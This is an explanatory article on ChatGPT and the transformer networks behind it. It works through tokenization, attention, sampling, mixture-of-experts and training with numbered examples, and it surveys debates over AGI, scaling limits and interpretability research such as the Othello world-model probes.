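# Large neural networks behind ChatGPT, and whether far more capable AI will follow

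## ChatGPT, the neural network behind it, and the question of what follows

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language, released by the American company OpenAI on 30 November 2022. It writes and translates text, produces computer code and pictures, and searches the web. Newer versions also carry out multi-step tasks on their own computer. At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

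ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. OpenAI trained it first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and use tools. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on the same general kind of network. The question of where ChatGPT leads is therefore mostly about how much more ability people can still get out of these networks, and whether something else will have to join or replace them.

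### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Numbers go in at one end (for a language model, numbers that stand for pieces of text), each layer does simple arithmetic on the results of the layer before it, and the numbers from the last layer are the output. The smallest working part is the unit, or "neuron", after a loose resemblance to a nerve cell. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. With two inputs:

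$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and $b$ is 4, the unit passes on 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. The adjustable numbers, here $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, are the network's parameters, though people often call them all weights. Engineers choose the number of layers and units and how they connect, but they don't set the parameters by hand.

The rule about negative sums looks like a detail, but without some such bend extra layers would add nothing. Multiplying by one set of weights and then by another comes to the same as multiplying once by a suitable third set, so a hundred layers would collapse into one. With the bend, a stack of layers can approximate very complicated relations between input and output. (Current language models use smoother bends than a hard cut at zero, for the same reason.)

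Training sets the parameters, which start as random numbers. A program gives the network an example with a known answer and measures the error in the network's output. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

An example with a single parameter shows the whole procedure. Suppose the output is $wx$, and an input of 2 should give 6. Starting from $w = 1$, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to $w$ is $2x(wx - 6) = -16$, so raising $w$ reduces the error. Raising $w$ by 0.05 times the size of the slope takes it to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the squared error down to 5.76. A second step reduces the error to about 2.07. Training a language model repeats this for billions of parameters at once, using an enormous quantity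 of text. Programmers cannot look up the resulting rules, because they did not write them and whatever the network has learned about French verbs or tax law is spread across its parameters.

A language model takes in the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. "Large" refers to the number of parameters. There is no official threshold, but most people now mean billions. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, which would fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017.

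### The model and the product

ChatGPT is the product that OpenAI has built around a trained neural network, called the model. Confusing the product with the model causes many problems in arguments about what AI can do.

The model itself is a file of parameters and a program that does the arithmetic. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the parameters. When a user sends a message, ChatGPT's software combines it with instructions from OpenAI, the earlier part of the conversation and, if the user allows it, notes saved from previous conversations (the "memory"). The model then computes a continuation of this text. Sometimes the continuation is a request for a tool such as web search. The software then runs the tool, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Separate filters check for material that OpenAI does not want users to see.

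ChatGPT can gain an ability without any change to its neural network. In late October 2026, users of Apple's iCloud became able to have ChatGPT check their mail and update their calendars. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) attribute this to a plugin, a connection to an outside service. Much everyday use now relies on such additions. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, said that early users came mostly for help with writing and code, and that over the past year they had moved into questions that need fresh information, including finance and health. ChatGPT searches the web to answer those questions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The network's training text ends on a certain date, so it cannot supply yesterday's share price without a search.

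The largest addition so far is probably the agent, a language model that software runs in a loop with tools to work through multi-step tasks. OpenAI introduced always-on agents called "dots" in September 2026. They ran on GPT-6 Astra, which ordinary Pro subscribers could also use in chat, but each dot also has a cloud computer and connections to the user's apps, and can start work without a prompt. Mediasat reports that dots can now sign in to websites and pay for purchases, with the user confirming each payment.

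One product name can also cover several networks. According to OpenAI, from October 2026 ordinary chat ran on GPT-6 Sol for most paying subscribers and on GPT-6 Luna for people on the free and cheapest plans. It said the "Pro" reasoning setting used GPT-6 Astra, and voice conversations used a separate model. People who disagree about how clever ChatGPT is may have been talking to different networks.

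### From GPT-1 to GPT-6.2

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". STL.News' *History of ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first GPT model to 2018, GPT-2 to 2019 and GPT-3 to 2020. The main visible change was size. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 was about 1,500 times as large as GPT-1. GPT-2 could already write coherent passages. GPT-3 could also summarise, answer questions and help with code, though it was still basically a program for continuing text, and few people outside the field ever tried it.

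ChatGPT was a free chat page that ran on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the model further on example conversations that people wrote and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it answered questions instead of just continuing the text. The company expected little from the launch. CafeF's *Chúc mừng sinh nhật ChatGPT 4 tuổi!* (2026) reports that its leaders called it a modest research preview and that some employees did not know it had happened. A million people signed up in five days, and about two months later the bank UBS estimated more than 100 million monthly users. Weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and passed a billion in August 2026, according to OpenAI announcements compiled in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). These numbers measure adoption, and they would look much the same if the product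 had become cheaper and easier to use without any improvement in the network.

The network behind ChatGPT changed with GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026. In mid-November OpenAI announced the current generation in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. On 23 November, paying users began to get a version of Sol adapted to conversation in ordinary chat, while everyone else stayed on GPT-6 Luna, as РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*. In OpenAI's internal tests, the new chat model met every requirement of especially complex instructions 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6, but it still failed more than one time in five. No independent source has confirmed these figures.

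Free Press Journal (2026) reports that on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI had come a long way from the "bumbling preview" of 2022. Altman has a commercial interest in making the older product look primitive, so the phrase alone doesn't prove progress, but in 2022 he was already calling the release an early demonstration with limitations. Semana's *ChatGPT cumple cuatro años* (2026) reprints his forecast from that year, in which he expected assistants that answer questions and give advice, later ones that carry out tasks, and eventually ones that discover new knowledge. Assistants that give advice arrived almost at once, and agents such as dots now do some tasks. It is harder to establish how much discovery there has been and how much of it the AI did.

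### Three claims that people run together

The thought that ChatGPT is an early and small step towards far more capable AI contains at least three separate claims:

1. The ChatGPT of 2022 was a small part of what has already come.
2. Today's systems are an early stage of far more capable ones.
3. The current method, extended, is enough to get there.

The "current method" here means pretraining a large transformer, mainly on text, then post-training it and letting it use tools. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the network learns to predict text. Post-training is all later training.

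The claim about the past is the easiest to check, because people have been testing these systems since 2022 and recording the results. But fast progress does not always continue. Airliners roughly tripled their cruising speed between the 1930s and the 1960s and, Concorde aside, have barely got faster since. Anyone who predicts fast progress in AI from its record so far needs a reason to think the causes of that progress will keep working.

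One can expect far more capable AI systems while denying that the current method will produce them. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for *Scientific American*, quotes Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, who thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. Bach has in mind a system more compact than a human being that has read far less than a person has but learns and reasons much better. Someone with this view may expect more from AI than OpenAI's customers do, and regard today's networks as a detour or as one component of the eventual machine.

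The method might also be good enough and far more capable systems still fail to appear, because the chips, electricity or money run out, or because people decide to stop. The last possibility has become more plausible. In an essay published on the anniversary and summarised by Free Press Journal, OpenAI proposed limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, which could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. It also said that in September it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI was not promising to halt, since it also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but predicting how capable AI will become depends partly on predicting what people will decide.

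People who have thought about all this mostly end up near one of four positions:

- AI will keep becoming more capable by the current method, given more computation, data and practice.
- AI will keep becoming more capable, but only once researchers find ideas that the current method lacks.
- The gains will level off, leaving systems not very different from today's.
- Ability will keep growing, but its effects on work and society will come slowly, because organisations take years to change how they do things.

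Altman expects growth to continue. 聯合新聞網's *ChatGPT滿4週年 阿特曼：2027年AI將迎新文藝復興* (2026) reports that, a day after the anniversary, he told an audience at an Amazon conference that technology would look entirely different at the end of 2027. He cited the acceleration of the past year and OpenAI's next models. His forecast deserves some caution because he was there to announce a wider partnership with Amazon.

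The expectation that progress would level off gained support in January 2026, when Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* tied the perception of a plateau to GPT-5.2, whose prose many users found worse than its predecessor's. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the writing and explained that most of the effort had gone into reasoning, coding and engineering. If that explanation is right, the prose suffered because OpenAI put its limited staff and time into other improvements, not because the method had reached its limit. The episode is still evidence against the idea that each new version must be better at everything. OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so GPT-5.2 cannot be used to judge whether progress stopped there.

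The slow-effects position concerns what happens after a capable system exists, so it is compatible with all three claims. It is easy to mistake for scepticism about the technology.

### Why "AGI" is a poor yardstick

Many people would simply ask whether ChatGPT is on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It is hard to say whether a particular system qualifies. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had perhaps arrived or was imminent. Musser found that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, but that by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

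During the 1990s, when AI had little funding or respect, a small group of researchers took up the idea of general thinking machines, although narrower programs were in fashion. They expected such machines to pass the human level eventually and saw nothing special about that level, which Ben Goertzel, one of the group, calls "an arbitrary point". Business leaders later adopted the term "artificial general intelligence", and many people now use it to mean what Goertzel's generation would have called superintelligence, or even a conscious machine.

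Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this combines capability and generality, which vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because one could ask them nearly anything. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He says that predicting the next word is a narrow task that requires broad knowledge of the world. Goertzel, who has used Astra, is not persuaded. He told Musser that it is faster than he is but does nothing he could not do himself, and he finds that it lacks a creative spark.

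Agüera y Arcas and Bach can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the current method will reach AGI, because they define it differently. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI has already been reached, and the interesting question is how much more capable systems will become. Bach requires a system to learn economically, so a network could match people at every intellectual task and still fail if it had to read the whole internet first. It makes more sense to ask which tasks a system completes, how often and at what cost, and to say whose definition of AGI one is using.

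In its anniversary essay, OpenAI named perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and it committed to publishing its progress on that measure, Free Press Journal reports. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so a lower score means better prediction. Scores are comparable only on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, and a falling score does not show which new tasks the model can do.

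## How the network produces text one piece at a time

ChatGPT produces an answer one token at a time, repeating the same calculation for each token. The network calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a much simpler program picks one. The prompt "The cat sat on the" is short enough to follow through every step.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. One half processed the English sentence, and the other half produced the German or French translation one token at a time. GPT models keep only the half that produces text.

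### Turning words into vectors

A small separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens. Engineers make its list of tokens in advance from a large sample of text. They start with single characters, merge the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, and repeat this thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 tokens for English and German together, and GPT-3 uses 50,257.

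With GPT-3's list, the prompt becomes five tokens. Four include the space before the word, so "The" at the start and " the" at the end are different entries. The network receives each entry's number, not its letters, which helps explain why chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry" for years.

Each number identifies one row of a table. The row, called the token's embedding, is a vector, or list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). Training sets these numbers along with all the other parameters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains embeddings as coordinates in space. After training, "raccoon" lies closer to "rabbit" than to "table", and the step from "Italy" to "Rome" may resemble the step from "France" to "Paris".

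The network also needs information about word order, since "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat sat on the cat" contain the same words. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding, built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, so that every position had its own pattern. They also tried learning the position vectors during training and got nearly identical results, but they kept the waves because these might still work on texts longer than any in the training data. Many current models instead rotate some of the vectors by an angle that grows with position, so that the comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

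### Attention

So far the vector for "sat" contains nothing about who sat. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another.

At each position the network multiplies the token's vector by three learned tables of numbers, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value flows into the first. For all positions at once:

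$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. $QK^T$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising $e \approx 2.718$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

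Two-number vectors are enough to see it work. Suppose the query at "sat" is (2, 0):

| Token | Key | Dot product with (2, 0) | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| cat | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.77 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.19 |

The weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding. If the values are (0, 1) for "The", (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat", the weighted sum is about (0.95, 0.23). Most of this sum comes from "cat", so the position of "sat" now carries some information about the cat.

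Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d to keep the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so with 64 entries, scores of 8 or −8 are common. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and they suspected that the slopes training relies on would shrink to almost nothing. Dividing by √d brings the variance of the scores back to 1.

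"On" and the second "the" are missing from the table because they come after "sat". The network sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. During training, this stops the network from copying the answer it is supposed to predict. The rule also excludes later words that would clarify a token's meaning. CSET gives the example of a sentence about a trophy that would not go into a suitcase "because it was too big". The network must compute its vectors for "it" without using "too big", and the earlier words don't settle whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Only the vectors at later tokens can combine "it" with "too big".

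One weighted average per token would blur many kinds of information together, so each layer runs several attention calculations side by side. Each calculation, called an attention head, has its own learned tables. The 2017 model by Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads per layer with 64-number keys, and GPT-3 uses 96 with 128-number keys. The team found that different heads in the 2017 model had learned different tasks, many apparently related to grammar and meaning.

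Attention became standard largely because it suits modern chips. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence word by word, and each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at the same time and connects any two of them in one step. The larger 2017 model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. On English-to-German translation it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.36 with more than three times as much computation.

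Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with itself and every earlier token. Five tokens make 15 pairs, while a million make about 500 billion, for every head in every layer. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens for very long texts.

### The rest of a layer

The network adds the output of attention to the existing vector. If the vector at "sat" was (1, 1), it becomes (1.95, 1.23).

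A feed-forward network, made of units like the one in the previous section, then processes each position separately. A unit with weights 1 and −1 and no constant turns (1.95, 1.23) into 0.72. If its outgoing weights are 0 and −1, it adds (0, −0.72) to the vector, which becomes (1.95, 0.51). In the 2017 model, each feed-forward network had 2,048 such units for vectors of 512 numbers, and GPT-3 keeps this four-to-one ratio.

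Each part only adds to the vector, so a running sum passes through the whole stack, and information from the embedding can reach the last layer without every layer having to copy it. This also helps training, because corrections can travel back along the same path. The network rescales the vectors around each step to keep the numbers from growing too large. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step.

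### From the last vector to a chosen token

The network uses only the vector at the final " the" to predict the next token. It takes the dot product of this vector with a learned vector for each token in the list, and the result is that token's score. In the 2017 model, these learned vectors were the same as the input embeddings. Suppose the final vector is (2, 1), and the vectors for "mat", "floor" and "moon" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The scores are then 3, 2 and 0. If these were the only tokens, softmax would turn the scores into probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

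The network's part ends there, and the remaining program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It could always take the likeliest one, but CSET notes that this can make text formulaic or repetitive. Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax:

| Temperature | mat | floor | moon |
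|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

At temperature 1, "moon" turns up about once in 28 draws, and at 0.5 about once in 460. The network's calculation is the same in both cases. So if someone asks ChatGPT the same question twice and gets two different answers, the random draw may be the only reason.

If the draw gives "mat", the program appends it and runs the network on "The cat sat on the mat". Then it might draw a full stop, and eventually a special token that marks the end of the answer. The program can't take back a token, though the model can write a correction later.

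The network reuses earlier work each time it runs to produce another token. Earlier tokens never draw on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The software stores them and computes only the new position. Price lists show traces of this. The documentation of the French company Mistral lists its Large 4 model at $0.70 per million input tokens, $0.07 per million cached input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. The network can process a long input in one run but needs a separate run for each output token, which is probably one reason output costs three times as much as uncached input.

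### Where GPT-3's 175 billion parameters sit

The steps above are enough to work out the size of GPT-3 by hand. Write $D$ for the length of its vectors, 12,288. In each layer, attention has four tables of $D \times D$ numbers: one each for queries, keys and values, and one that combines the output of the heads. The feed-forward part has a table of $D \times 4D$ leading into its units and another of $4D \times D$ leading out. That makes $4D^2 + 8D^2 = 12D^2$ per layer, and with 96 layers:

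$$12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 174 \text{ billion}$$

The token table adds about 0.6 billion parameters (50,257 rows of 12,288 numbers each), and smaller components bring the total close to the official 175 billion. The feed-forward parts hold two thirds of the parameters in the layers.

The network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce a token, whether that token is a comma or a hard step in a proof.

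### Running only part of the network

Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of this work. A layer has many feed-forward parts, called experts, instead of one, and a small router scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The idea is older than the transformer, and the 2017 paper compares the transformer with an existing mixture-of-experts translation system.

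Mistral Large 4 is a recent example. Mistral published its weights on 29 October 2026, after three weeks of extra training, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. According to Maier (2026) in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and sends each token through 4 of 128 experts, plus one expert that all tokens share. That leaves 49 billion parameters active per token, or 52 billion with the embedding and output layers. The 52 billion figure also appears in news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which takes it from Mistral's model card. Large 4 therefore has six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many for each token. Mistral built its much smaller Small 4 the same way, with 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters active.

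The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer that has them. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, so the word "expert" is misleading.

This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that even after compression to four bits per number, the file is about 610 gigabytes and needs four data-centre processors. No Mac on sale could hold that version in memory.

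A model with a trillion parameters can thus do less computation per token than GPT-3 did in 2020. Parameter count also doesn't rank models by ability. On a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Large 4 came tenth of the 23 models that Maier compared.

### Images and sound

The layers can also process vectors that come from sources other than words, such as images. Software typically cuts an image into small squares. A square of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values each is a list of 768 numbers, and an extra network, the vision encoder, converts it into a vector of the length the transformer uses. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of these squares. Their vectors join those of the words in one sequence, and attention works across both. Mistral Large 4 has a vision encoder of this general kind, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large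 4*.

Models process sound similarly, but divide it into slices lasting a fraction of a second instead of into squares. To produce speech, some models predict sound codes from a fixed list, just as they predict words, and a separate decoder turns the codes into audio. The term "language model" has therefore become loose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for large transformers that process code, images or tool commands as well as ordinary language.

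### Do errors multiply?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued in lectures in 2023 that producing text this way is doomed. Suppose each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. An answer of $n$ tokens is then right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially with length:

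| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If this is right, better training only delays the problem, because an answer ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower to be as reliable. The argument also matched what people saw at the time. CSET, whose examples come from a 2022 OpenAI model, says generated text generally becomes less coherent the further it gets from the prompt.

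A text can often continue in several acceptable ways. A cat can sit on the floor as well as on the mat, and a proof can take several routes. This is a common reply to LeCun's argument, but it weakens the argument less than people think, because he defined an error as leaving the whole set of correct answers. Having more correct answers makes $e$ smaller, but the decline is still exponential. The reply does succeed against anyone who defines $e$ as the share of tokens on which the model's best guess differs from the original text.

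The assumption that errors are independent is weaker. Most tokens in an answer are nearly determined by the preceding text, and mistakes cluster at a few hard decisions or in questions the model can't handle at all. Among 100-token answers that average one bad token each, about 37% have no bad tokens if the errors are independent. If the errors come in clumps of ten, with one clump in every ten answers, 90% have none. The error rate per token is 1% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine how many long answers are right.

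## How predicting text trains the network, and what it learns

A transformer with random numbers in its tables can carry out every step in the previous section, but it produces gibberish. Pretraining turns the random numbers into useful ones. It needs no labels from people, because the text itself provides the correct answers. If a text contains "Mary had a little lamb", the correct prediction after "Mary had a little" is "lamb". Developers can therefore train on anything people have written, though the supply of good text is limited.

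### Measuring a prediction

CSET goes through the nursery rhyme word by word. Given only "Mary", the network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the training program looks up the probability the network gave to "had". They then do the same for "a" after "Mary had", and so on. A transformer handles all these positions in one run, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 999 exercises at once.

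The penalty for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the real next token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs 0.69 and 1/1,000 costs 6.9. The loss is the average penalty:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the probability the network gave to token $x_i$, given the tokens before it. Suppose three correct tokens got probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalties are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.386. Perplexity is $e^{1.386} = 4$. The network did as well as if it had split its probability evenly among four tokens each time, since 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 and 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 both equal 1/64.

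The loss never reaches zero on real text, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. Over many texts, the network gets the lowest loss by giving each continuation a probability equal to how often it occurs.

### Backpropagation

Once the program has the loss, it must work out how much each parameter contributed to it. In the previous section's three-token example, the final vector was (2, 1), and the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.71, "floor" 0.26 and "moon" 0.04. If the text actually continues with "floor", the penalty is 1.35.

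With softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one:

| Token | Its vector | Probability | Slope for its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| floor | (1, 0) | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| moon | (−1, 2) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A negative slope means a higher score would lower the loss. The score is a dot product, so the slopes for the "floor" vector are −0.74 × (2, 1), or (−1.48, −0.74). If the program adjusts each of the three token vectors by subtracting 0.1 times its slopes, the probability of "floor" rises from 0.26 to 0.41.

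The final vector also contributed to the error. To find its slopes, the program multiplies each token's vector by the slope for that token's score and adds the results. This gives about (−0.07, 0.78), so the vector's second number should have been smaller. The final vector is the last layer's output, not a parameter, so the program uses these two slopes to calculate slopes for that layer's weights and inputs. It then uses the input slopes to do the same for the layer below, and continues down to the embeddings. This procedure, called backpropagation, is the chain rule from calculus applied from the output back to the input.

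Backpropagation greatly reduces the computation needed to train a network. Changing each of GPT-3's parameters slightly, one at a time, to measure the effect on the loss would take 175 billion runs for a single adjustment. Backpropagation calculates how the loss changes with every parameter in one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run.

In practice the program averages the slopes over a large batch of texts before it changes anything, and the steps are much smaller than 0.1. It then repeats this with the next batch, and recent models train on trillions of tokens in total. Developers also measure the loss on texts they kept out of training, since a network could lower its training loss by memorising the training texts. The loss on these held-out texts falls in a regular way as networks grow, as the next section describes.

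### Why prediction rewards knowledge

A predictor that only counts which words follow which has limited accuracy. CSET gives the prompt "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". Grammar is enough to predict that a name comes next, but to put a high probability on "Kate", the network needs parameters that somehow hold the fact. For prompts like "3,417 + 2,586 =", memorizing each answer is impractical because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. Parameters that carry out addition lower the loss on all of these sums.

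Networks also learn things that nobody explicitly trained them to do. In 2017 OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character in product reviews. CSET recounts that the researchers then found a part of the network that was extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. This distinction presumably helped the network make predictions, because angry customers continue their sentences differently from happy ones.

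*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) gives a philosophical account of how text could teach a network more than word patterns. Pietsch compares training to an experimenter who varies one condition at a time. Changing "France" to "Italy" in "the capital of France is" changes the next word, while adding "as everyone knows" in front doesn't. Over enough varied text, training separates the words that make a difference from those that don't, and Pietsch argues that this recovers causal structure. He adds that the structure matches the world only if the texts are well chosen. A network trained on a million pages that repeat a myth would learn to predict the words of the myth.

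The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so minimising next-token loss is the same as maximising the probability of whole documents. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, note that this equivalence ignores how much computation the predictions require. The prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" has a definite continuation, but nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers. A network producing the factors token by token will fail once the numbers are big enough.

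Cao and Vempala still prove that once a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by more than a tiny amount, no checker of limited size can reliably tell the model's next $k$ tokens from real ones. A checker here is a small program that reads the opening of a real document and the next $k$ tokens, which come either from the document or from the model, and looks for some flaw, such as an invalid step in a derivation. The result holds because if a checker flags the model's continuations more often than the real ones, by an average margin of $\alpha$, then making the flagged continuations less likely lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. The developers don't need to know what the checkers look for. The size of the network grows only polynomially with $k$ and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

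This explains why training on one token at a time can produce coherent paragraphs, but the theorem's setting differs from ChatGPT's. It covers recurrent networks, not transformers, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. The bound on the network's running time also grows exponentially with $k$. Cao and Vempala present the result as an answer to the worry that errors accumulate, which is the basis of LeCun's argument in the previous section. But each check in their definition starts from genuine text, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that continues from its own bad opening.

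### A board game inside a network

A theorem about a trained network's outputs doesn't explain how the network produces them. The cleanest early experiment on this question used Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which a player places a disc and flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "E3", each a single token, without the rules, the board or any information about which squares are neighbours.

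On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on the test games.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from the Othello network's internal vectors whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on about 26%, so the probe's accuracy depended partly on what the Othello network had learned.

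Even a successful probe might be picking up information that the network never uses. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the internal vectors until the probe's output showed one altered square, then let the network finish its calculation. The predicted moves shifted to fit the altered board, although the list of moves given to the network had not changed. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network uses the board information.

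Linear probes had failed, with errors above 20%, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and that a linear probe can easily read this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

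So predicting a sequence can lead a network to compute the hidden state that generates it. It is less clear how much of this carries over to language. Othello has 60 possible moves and exact rules, and the training games contained only legal moves. Nobody can write down the equivalent of the board for a newspaper article and compare it with a probe's output.

### Intermediate steps in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar evidence in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used a substitute network that imitates parts of the original but has components that are easier to label. They traced which components influence which others, then changed the corresponding activity in the real model.

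Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's components for Texas and activated those for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin operating alongside the two-step route, so the model uses both memory and reasoning.

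Researchers tested whether a language model plans ahead by having it complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Changing these components at the line break altered the last word of the second line, while the same change at other positions had no effect. A network that outputs one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

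Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. The published cases are the successes, which establish that such mechanisms exist but are weak evidence of how often the model uses them.

More recent work from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), helps with the question of frequency. It introduces a tool that turns a vector from the middle of a model into a list of words. For each layer, the researchers averaged over a thousand prompts to calculate how a small change in a vector affects the probability of every token the model might produce, now or later. The highest-scoring words are roughly the ones the vector makes the model more likely to produce, even if it never produces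 them.

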